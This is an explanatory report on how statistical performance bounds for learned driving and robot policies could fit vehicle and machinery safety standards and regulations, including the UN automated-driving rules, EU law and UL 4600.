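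Engineers wrote the reward in this demonstration by hand. For a learned reward, the data stage would also have to cover the human demonstrations, including who gave them, which situations they missed and how consistent they were. The log would need to record the reward's features, the prior and the assumed reliability of the demonstrators. An assessor could then examine what a posterior bound depends on.

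### Revisions under way

ISO is revising three of these documents, and the changes to ISO 26262 matter most for trained policies. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said that the third edition would adapt the software part to machine learning. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) expects a second draft at the end of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO began studying a working draft of a new ISO 21448 in July 2026, and in February it marked PAS 8800 for revision. An operator seeking approval in 2026 therefore has to work with the current editions:

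| Standard or method | What it requires | Would a bound fit? | What is missing for a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazard ratings, specified behaviour, numerical targets for random hardware faults, rigorous process and testing for software | Not as a software target; possibly as supporting evidence, or for a backup system under Shinde and colleagues' proposal | Written requirements that do not depend on the reward |
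| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Acceptance criteria, validation targets, a search for unknown hazards | Yes, if it bounds harm in a defined class of scenarios | A way to find hazards that the reward ignores |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI component, managed data, a project-specific argument | Yes, if the developer justifies the link from the score to safety | Guidance on reinforcement learning and on checking an inferred reward |
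| ISO/TS 5083 | Risk criteria, validation metrics, a safety case, monitoring after launch | Yes, as one validation result for the whole vehicle | Probably the same guidance as in PAS 8800 |
| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | A six-stage argument with evidence at each stage | Yes, in verification | Requirements for demonstrations, features, the prior and the model of the demonstrator |

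## What do vehicle regulators accept as proof of safety?

Even if the shuttle follows the ISO standards, its operator needs an authority's approval to run it on public roads in Europe, and in the United States its manufacturer has to certify it against federal standards. Regulators increasingly want a safety case, which can include statistical evidence. They have mostly avoided specifying how much risk is acceptable, or how confident anyone must be that a vehicle stays below that level.

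### The new UN rules and their legal status

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, or GTR 26, takes much the same approach for countries that do not, including the United States. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that all the major car markets backed the texts.

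Regulation 185 has no legal force yet, and no authority can approve the shuttle under it in 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by 30 January 2027. Otherwise it takes effect on that date, except in countries that objected or gave notice that they would not apply it from then.

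GTR 26 leaves more to each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that participating countries should start their own process for adopting some or all of it, and can give written notice if they conclude that they cannot. China's delegate said in January that China's own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to meeting records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

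Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals. A Swiss delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covers authorities that only receive an approval from abroad, and a British delegate answered that it covers only the authority that grants the approval. One authority's judgement of a statistical bound could therefore open many markets, even if the other authorities have no one who can check the statistics.

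### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control hazards. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require it to cover the driving system's whole life cycle and to be audited. An auditor could use dated records to check whether the operator settled the planner and the method before anyone looked at the held-out trips, but an audit of procedures can't confirm that a bound from high-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) is correct.

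Under Regulation 185, the type-approval authority reviews the safety case, while under GTR 26 a designated assessor can do so, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Reviewers can also run confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of this provision, on GlobalAutoRegs, would let them choose scenarios based on the manufacturer's safety claims and test inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its boundary or outside it. If the shuttle's ODD ends at dusk, the reviewer could test it then, in conditions that a bound from daytime logs does not cover.

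Evidence from simulation must pass a credibility assessment. A June 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Some of the requirements concern the qualifications of the people who run the tools. Ordinary HCOPE uses no simulator, so it would largely avoid this scrutiny. A posterior bound would face it if the operator estimated the new planner's feature totals from simulated trips. It is less clear whether the assessment would cover doubly robust estimators, which start from a learned model's predictions, so a cautious operator would document that model as if it were a simulator.

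After launch, manufacturers must report serious occurrences promptly and broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, supports this but wants the reports to include miles driven, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers that sell cars in the United States, objected that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A low threshold would make the injury rate easier to measure, since minor injuries are more common, but the rate would then be weak evidence about serious ones.

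The European Commission is also studying measures that could give earlier warning than crashes do. Its October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of human drivers. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When crashes are rare, the other 11.7% means many false alarms. If the same figure applied to whole shuttle trips, about 23,000 of the operator's 200,000 logged trips would look riskier than a typical crash. A measure like this can help engineers decide which recordings to watch, but it does not give a crash rate.

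### The competent and careful driver

The UN texts require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no numerical threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes GTR 26 as avoiding a single "bright-line performance metric" in favour of the safety case.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about much else, but both told NHTSA in February that this benchmark needs objective criteria. The Alliance added that the draft did not make clear how much validation would be "sufficient" and so risked requiring endless testing. This objection suggests that the draft does not set a required confidence level.

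A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they interpret the benchmark. It mentions approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour. The choice of approach affects what a bound would have to show.

A reference driver is a simple model of what a good driver could manage. If it reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, at 25 km/h it travels 5.2 metres before braking and 3.4 metres while braking. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time, so the shuttle must too. At 7 metres, even the reference driver would hit the pedestrian. The model therefore determines which collisions are avoidable, and a statistical bound could limit the share of these that the shuttle fails to avoid. A behaviour-based approach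 would presumably check instead whether the shuttle does what careful drivers do, such as slowing beside parked vans. A policy trained on human driving might do well on this check, but the assessor would look at the driving and would not need the learned reward.

Crash statistics give a third measure of safety, but the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. There is no agreed crash rate for careful drivers, but if they crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's advantage would shrink to 64%.

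The draft also contained requirements that no amount of data could prove, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". By the rule of three, after n trips without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 3/n, which never reaches zero. The Alliance asked NHTSA to rewrite such provisions in terms of unreasonable risk. That wording would suit statistical evidence better, but it would also allow some collisions that the stricter wording forbids.

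### Guidance, and the problem of AI

A guidance and interpretation document will help authorities apply both texts consistently. The version of 13 November 2026 includes guidance on how to structure a safety case and provide evidence for each requirement. The UN forum received it as an informal paper at its November session and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A summary of the May draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the document is meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones, so it won't supply the missing threshold.

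In a paper dated 30 September and listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement.

The drafters have only begun to discuss AI. In October, Japan proposed an approach to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the action. Its paper lists three worries: nobody can see how the model reaches a decision, engineers may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the working group first identify the issues, then discuss possible special requirements, and only then amend the rules.

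Off-policy evaluation works the same way on such systems whether or not anyone understands the model, because it needs only the probability of each action. But it doesn't help with the third worry, because an expected return or an injury rate doesn't identify the cause of any particular crash.

Later in October, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system" under which a company's procedures would govern data, training, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve each model update. Skipping re-approval fits poorly with statistical bounds, which don't carry over from one update to the next. The approved procedure would have to require a new calculation, on new held-out trips, before each release.

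Ownership of the data could also be a problem. The United Kingdom is considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system on its own, before a manufacturer fits it to a vehicle. Its paper lists withheld information as a possible difficulty. With HCOPE, the supplier might hold the old planner's action probabilities while the operator holds the trip records, and neither could calculate the bound without the other's data.

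### The EU's indicative figure

The EU regulates type approval of fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426, whose current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026 and includes that year's amendment. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour as an indicative value, but manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate that the risk is not unreasonable. An authority therefore could not reject the shuttle merely because its operator chose a different measure, and meeting the footnote's figure would not by itself entitle the operator to approval.

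A limit on deaths per hour allows a slow vehicle more deaths per mile than a fast one. For a shuttle averaging 10 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles in the RAND report. For a motorway coach averaging 50 miles per hour, the same hourly rate is one death per 500 million miles. An authority could reasonably ask the operator for both the hourly and the per-mile rate.

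The European Commission (2025) and its Joint Research Centre provide guidance on interpreting the regulation and proving compliance. It describes three probabilistic methods for estimating risk.

The first samples scenarios and weights the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose that in 99% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians there is plenty of time to stop, and in 1% there is little. An analyst simulates 10,000 encounters of each kind and finds no injuries in the easy ones and 50 in the hard ones. The estimated injury rate is

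0.99 × 0/10,000 + 0.01 × 50/10,000 = 0.00005

or one injury per 20,000 encounters. Simulating 20,000 encounters in their natural proportions would have produced only about one injury, too few for a useful estimate.

Scenario sampling runs the new planner and uses weights to correct for a change in the mix of traffic, whereas HCOPE keeps the traffic as it was and uses weights to correct for a change of planner. The weights in scenario sampling don't multiply over 100 decisions, but the analyst has to know the true mix of traffic. If the analyst assumes that hard encounters make up 1% of the total and they actually make up 3%, the true injury rate is three times the estimate.

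Bounding the overall injury rate would also require simulating many more easy encounters than estimating it does. By the rule of three, 10,000 easy encounters without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Because easy encounters are so common, they could contribute up to 0.000297 to the overall rate, about six times the estimate for all encounters.

The third method, road testing with decomposed failure rates, breaks a fatality into steps and measures each one. (The second, replay, needs a closer look below.) Suppose pedestrians step out on 1% of trips, or 0.04 times per hour, and that one in ten failures to yield would kill someone. Then

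0.04 × p × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

so the probability p of failing to yield must be below one in 40,000. Showing this takes 120,000 encounters without a failure, or 3 million hours of ordinary service, instead of the 30 million needed to measure deaths directly. The whole saving comes from the assumption that only one failure in ten is fatal. If the true share were one in two, a shuttle that just met the target would kill people at five times the indicative rate. The calculation also leaves out every other way in which the shuttle could kill someone.

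### Replaying the logs compared with off-policy evaluation

In the second method, the developer runs a software version through the complete historical logs and counts how often it would have failed. Like HCOPE, this method evaluates how a planner would have performed on trips it never made.

If the new planner replayed all 50,000 logged hours without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. That is 600 times the indicative figure, so the log is far too short. HCOPE's limit is 131 times higher than replay's, because replay gets an outcome for every trip, while uneven weights reduce HCOPE's effective sample to about 1,500 trips.

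Replay gets those extra outcomes by assuming that recorded or simulated traffic behaves as real people would. Suppose that on a share e of all trips, the replay shows no harm but the real trip would have caused some. The true rate of harm can then exceed the replayed rate by e. For a limit of one injury per million trips, e must be below one in a million, and a longer log does not reduce e.

HCOPE and replay are closely related, as the case of two deterministic planners that agree on 99% of decisions shows. On the roughly 37% of trips where the planners make identical choices throughout, replay needs no assumption about how people would react, because the vehicle would have behaved exactly as it did. On the other 63%, replay uses the simulator's results, so someone has to defend the simulator's model. HCOPE counts all of those trips as harmful if the return is the share of trips without an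 injury, which makes its answer too pessimistic to use.

| | Replay of whole logs | HCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A credible simulator | The old planner's action probabilities |
| Reactions of other people | Recorded or simulated | Real, to actions the old planner took |
| Deterministic planners | Can evaluate them | Usually learns only from trips on which the planners agree |
| Main source of error | Bias, which more logs do not remove | Variance, which more logs reduce |
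| Danger in repeated use | Engineers tune the planner to the logs | The same |

An operator could report trips where the planners diverged separately from trips where they did not. An assessor would then know how much of a clean replay is based on events that really happened, and could concentrate on the trips with a divergence. Reporting both figures would probably be more persuasive than reporting either alone, and the developer would only need to record where each replay first departs from the log.

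### American self-certification

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority reviews the shuttle's planner before launch. Much of NHTSA's recent work on the federal safety standards has consisted of removing text. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules that deleted obsolete provisions, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It began taking comments on 31 July 2026 and will continue until at least 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on methods of verification and validation.

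Congress could go further. A 2026 bill would require safety cases for automated trucks, but not for passenger shuttles. The *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from January, includes a bracketed passage that would treat the automated system as the driver.

A safety case may not change much if nobody outside the company reads it. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance replies, in effect, that outside review is still subjective, because rules about a company's processes depend on the judgement of whoever applies them and set no minimum level of safety. For statistical bounds, Consumer Reports has the stronger case, because a reviewer can check with little subjective judgement whether the trips were held out, whether the weights average 1 and whether the planner changed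 after the calculation.

A federal standard could in principle contain a bound, but the law requires standards to be objective and measurable. HCOPE could come close to meeting that requirement if the standard fixed the outcome, the error rate, the cap and the way to split the data, because any two analysts with the same log would then get the same number. NHTSA would still depend on the manufacturer's log, which it could not reproduce in a laboratory. A posterior bound would also need an official prior and model of how people choose, and a regulator seems unlikely to write either into law.

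Once a vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer can still face a recall even if the average safety record is good, as Waymo did over its school-bus fault.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets British ministers authorise self-driving vehicles. It requires them to publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In 2025 the government announced that passenger pilots would begin in 2026 and that the Act would be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

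To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act gives no figure, but the risk is a probability, and infractions are much more common than deaths. If ministers accepted one infraction per 1,000 trips, 3,000 trips without an infraction using the new planner would be enough. If the shuttle's existing log contained no infractions, it would support a rough estimate of one in 500, although HCOPE's guaranteed bound would be far weaker. The operator would need to define the return as the share of trips without an infraction, because a learned reward might score rolling slowly through a red light highly if the demonstrators did it often enough.

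### Has any regulator ruled on such a bound?

No vehicle regulator appears to have publicly accepted or rejected an HCOPE bound or a posterior bound as evidence of safety. But manufacturers regard much of a safety case as confidential, and the Alliance listed protecting business information among its concerns about GTR 26. A regulator could therefore have rejected a bound, or accepted one as a minor item among hundreds, without the public knowing.

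Under the rules themselves, HCOPE has a better chance of acceptance than a posterior bound on learned reward. The EU allows other metrics, and the UN's safety case can include any relevant evidence, so an operator could submit an HCOPE bound on injuries or infractions and argue for its assumptions. A posterior bound on learned reward would face an objection before anyone examined its prior, because the benchmarks in all these rules concern harm, lawful conduct or comparison with a human driver, not reward.

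## What would it take to certify a learned robot policy?

A robot arm that packs boxes can repeat its task thousands of times behind a fence, and most failed attempts do nothing worse than drop a box. Its developer can therefore test the new policy directly, without old logs or importance weights. The performance bound is calculated the same way however the policy was trained, so nobody has to defend a learned reward. However, most of this evidence is about whether the robot finishes its task, not whether it hurts anyone, which is the concern of robot safety rules.

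### Counting successes

Suppose the arm succeeds in k of n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of k or more successes is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials succeed. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. With any lower p, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

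If every trial succeeds, only the last term remains, so pⁿ = 0.05 and p = 0.05^(1/n). The rule of three approximates this formula. For 50 successes in 50 trials, p is 0.942, which gives 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 94%. A single failure in those 50 trials would lower the bound to 91%.

An arm that makes one attempt every two minutes makes 3,000 in 100 hours, enough to show a success rate of 99.9% if none fails. Showing that injuries occur at most once per million attempts would take 3 million injury-free attempts, or about six weeks with 100 arms running nonstop. That is expensive but possible if instrumented dummies can stand in for people.

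*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar bound to a robot that had learned from demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The robot attempted the task 50 times in each of two new settings. With unfamiliar objects nearby, none of them red, it succeeded 38 times, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, and the bound was 3.5%.

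Clopper-Pearson would give a lower bound of about 2.8% for those 4 successes. Vincent and colleagues get a tighter bound by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so two laboratories with identical results would report different bounds. After 50 successes in 50 trials, their formula gives a bound of 100% whenever the random number exceeds 0.95. The procedure is still wrong no more than 5% of the time, but an assessor would be unlikely to accept a claim that the robot never fails.

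Statistical bounds can also cover the whole distribution of a measured quantity. With 50 trials, the margin is 17 percentage points, the same as in Hoeffding's bound, and it holds at every threshold at once. A developer could apply this to peak contact force, which is a better indicator of injury than task success is.

All these bounds assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing to test until enough favourable results appear, and against testing while the light changes at sunset. Repetition can also mislead, because a laboratory that tests five starting positions ten times each has run 50 trials but learned little about a sixth position.

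### Comparing two policies

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy beats the old one. They may run 20 trials of each, find no clear winner and run 20 more, which invalidates an ordinary test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure called STEP that avoids this problem. The developer sets a maximum number of trials and an error rate, and STEP spreads the permitted error over all the possible stopping points.

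In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained version in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. When two large robot models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, 100 trials of each were not enough to tell them apart. Developers who release small improvements will often have this problem.

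Partial credit can speed up the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) scores how much of a task each policy completes and stops testing when the evidence is strong enough. This method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. But a progress score has the same weakness as a reward, since a robot can complete most of a task and still crush someone's hand.

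### Guarantees for unseen environments

A Clopper-Pearson bound needs trials that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes bounds allow engineers to train and certify on the same examples, because they include a penalty for fitting the examples too closely. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots. The engineers choose a distribution P₀ over policies before seeing any data, train on N example environments and end up with a new distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

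expected cost ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

The cost here is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training moved P from P₀. P₀ is called a prior, but it doesn't have to describe anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any P₀ fixed in advance, so it is a confidence bound rather than a credible bound.

Majumdar and colleagues had a simulated ground robot choose among 50 steering rules. A bound calculated from 100 example environments guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that at least 82.2% of runs would be free of collisions. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4% at the same confidence. The true rate was about 91% to 92% in both cases. For a simulated arm with a neural-network policy trained on 2,000 objects, the bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% at grasping new objects, and the arm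 grasped 82% of 1,000 new ones.

A small drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated environments, succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The flights alone give a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 72%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the guarantee, which strictly covers only the simulated environments. An extension allows for limited differences between training and use. In one simulated test with larger obstacles, it guaranteed a success rate of 80.3% from 5,000 environments, while the true rate was about 92%.

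As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, the bound certifies a distribution P over policies. It limits the average cost of policies drawn from P, so a manufacturer that draws one policy and installs it in every robot could still have drawn a bad one. Ruling out rare harm also takes many environments. Suppose that one of the 50 steering rules never collided in training and P gave it probability 1. Even with a tighter form of the bound, showing fewer than one collision per million runs at 99% confidence would take about 17.5 million environments. A fast simulator could supply them, but someone would have to show that they resemble real rooms.

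### Adding simulated trials

If simulation is cheap but biased, a few real trials can correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation alone. Their method, SureSim, estimates

real performance = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

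SureSim estimates a robot policy's real-world performance by adding two averages. The first is the average score in simulation, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated scores in paired trials, where the same setup is run both ways. The second average corrects the simulator's bias, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both. In tests of an arm picking up toy kitchen items, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more testing. The gain depends on how well simulation predicts individual real outcomes, and SureSim gave no benefit when the correlation between the two was about −0.05.

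Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, instead use simulators only to help choose bets in a statistical test. To test a candidate failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before each real trial. If μ is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rejects μ if the gambler reaches 20. The values that aren't rejected form a confidence interval. A poor simulator makes this interval wider but can't make it invalid. In their experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

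Even a perfect simulator could not improve on the exact bound when no trial has ended in failure. The largest permitted bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) after each trial without a failure. After 50 of these trials, the money reaches 20 units only if μ is at least 5.8%, which is also the Clopper-Pearson limit. These methods save many trials when robots fail fairly often, but few when the aim is to show that injuries are extremely rare.

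### What the newest robot models achieve

Recent tests of large models report task success with wide intervals. *LEAF* (2026) used general-purpose AI models as robot policies on 40 tasks, each in three variants. *R²-WAM* (2026) tested specialised robot models on a real shirt-folding task, with 20 trials per condition.

| Model and test | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first attempt (*LEAF*) | 50% | 41% to 59% |
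| GPT-6 Astra, within three attempts (*LEAF*) | 87% | 79% to 92% |
| π0.5, familiar shirt and position (*R²-WAM*) | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| π0.5, new shirt and position (*R²-WAM*) | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Fast-WAM, every shirt condition (*R²-WAM*) | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.5% and 82.5% in *LEAF*, and the difference from GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant. These figures are averages over many tasks, whereas three successes in three trials of a single task would give a lower bound of only 37% on its success rate. Counting success within three attempts is reasonable for a robot that drops a sponge, but a retry does not undo an injury.

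*Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and warns that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator. A Toyota Research Institute team followed better practice in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), comparing policies in blind, randomised trials to keep evaluators' expectations from influencing the results. Success rate is the most common measure for robot foundation models, according to *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance* (2026), but none of the figures in the table is a bound on injuries.

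### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most industrial and service robots. It excludes motor vehicles under EU type approval, such as the shuttle, and machinery for temporary research use in laboratories. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

The Regulation treats machine learning more strictly when it performs a safety function, a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. For example, a learned vision system that stops a saw when it detects a hand performs a safety function, while a policy that only decides where to put a box normally does not. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need assessment by an outside body, two of which concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour",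 and machines with such systems built in.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term. It could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include networks that engineers trained and then froze. Until authorities settle the question, a manufacturer whose frozen network performs a safety function would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

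An unplanned digital change, such as a software update, counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. The Regulation sets no success rate or confidence level that a learned system must reach, so a bound could support an application but could not decide the outcome.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

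The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that manufacturers could otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without these added requirements, though it already requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space.

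### Robot standards and failure rates

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following standards. ISO 13849 grades the safety-related parts of a machine's control system by how often they fail dangerously:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Engineers calculate level d from the failure rates of components, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect, not by running a robot for 3 million hours. As in ISO 26262, the numbers apply to hardware, and software has to follow a controlled development process. The box-packing arm's 100 hours without a failure would show only that its policy fails less than about 0.03 times per hour, a bound 30,000 times the upper limit for level d.

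ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in one part and their installation in another. The revision makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including some that carry people or physically assist them, but its 2014 edition excludes medical devices. For humanoids, ISO began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. These robots need separate rules because cutting the power, the usual emergency response, can make them fall on someone.

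### Certifying a safety layer instead

The usual solution is to leave the learned policy uncertified and put a conventional safety system between it and the motors. The policy can output any movement command, but the safety system limits speed and force and stops the arm if a person comes too close.

Suppose the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and about 0.15 metres while braking. The system must therefore begin to stop the arm when the person is at least 0.89 metres away, plus allowances for sensor error and an outstretched hand. This calculation does not depend on the policy or its reward, so the manufacturer can retrain the policy without redoing the calculation.

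If every movement within the limits is harmless, then

rate of harm ≤ rate at which the safety system fails dangerously

and a system at level d keeps the rate below one per million hours. An assessor can accept this even if the policy packs boxes badly. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a related design for large robot models, in which the model only proposes actions and a model-based shield guards against unsafe ones. The paper's reason is that such models neither represent the consequences of an action nor have a way to abstain. If a shield relies on a learned prediction of danger, however, that prediction may itself perform a safety function and need outside assessment.

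The approach fails when movements within the limits can hurt someone. A slow, gentle arm can still cut a person with a knife or hand over the wrong medicine. It also fails when stopping is dangerous, or when the task requires more force than the limits allow.

### A robot that lifts a patient

Lifting a patient combines several of these problems. Earlier ISO guidance on shared workspaces suggested a limit of 140 newtons for pressing against a person's chest, while holding up a 70-kilogram patient takes about 690 newtons. The robot can't keep its distance from the patient, and stopping halfway may leave a frightened person hanging from its arms. A conventional system can still limit speed, check the load and lock the brakes if power fails, but it can't tell whether the policy has put an arm under the patient's shoulders or neck.

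The developer then needs evidence about the policy's own choices. If a hospital accepted one dangerous lift in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 lifts with no dangerous ones. At ten minutes each, 20 robots could do this with mannequins in about three and a half months, but mannequins do not panic or grab the bed rail as patients might. The legal route may also differ, because AI-enabled medical devices that qualify as high-risk stay under the AI Act's own duties from August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

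A developer could avoid much of this by giving the policy a smaller job. A carer could fit the sling and a conventional hoist could do the lifting, while the learned policy only drives the empty hoist to the bedside. Limits on speed and distance work again for that task.

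## Where could such a bound fit in a UL 4600 safety case?

UL 4600 is the American standard for products that operate without human supervision. Unlike ISO 13849, which grades a robot's control system by its failure rate, it sets no failure rate. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it also contains no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. Developers define acceptable risk for their own product and then argue that the product achieves it. A statistical bound could support any claim in that argument, but the standard gives assessors no figure to compare the bound with. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore describes UL 4600 as more a standard of care than a certification procedure.

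### What the standard requires

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. It extended the standard to driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Much of the standard consists of prompts, topics that the safety case should address. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list the prompts' grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and "pitfall".

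The lists are deliberately incomplete, and developers have to add the hazards of their own route. They can't ignore a hazard just because the ODD excludes it. The shuttle's ODD excludes snow, for example, but its operator must still argue that the shuttle can end a trip safely if unforecast snow falls.

The scope text from UL (2023) includes the effects of biased or incomplete machine-learning data and of inaccurate simulation models. It excludes ride quality that has no bearing on safety. A learned reward usually combines comfort and safety, so a bound on the total reward partly reflects things that don't belong in the safety case.

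An independent assessor has to review the case. According to Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide). Experts within the development team make the detailed technical assessment. An off-policy bound could therefore pass without any outsider recalculating it, unless the operator asks for that.

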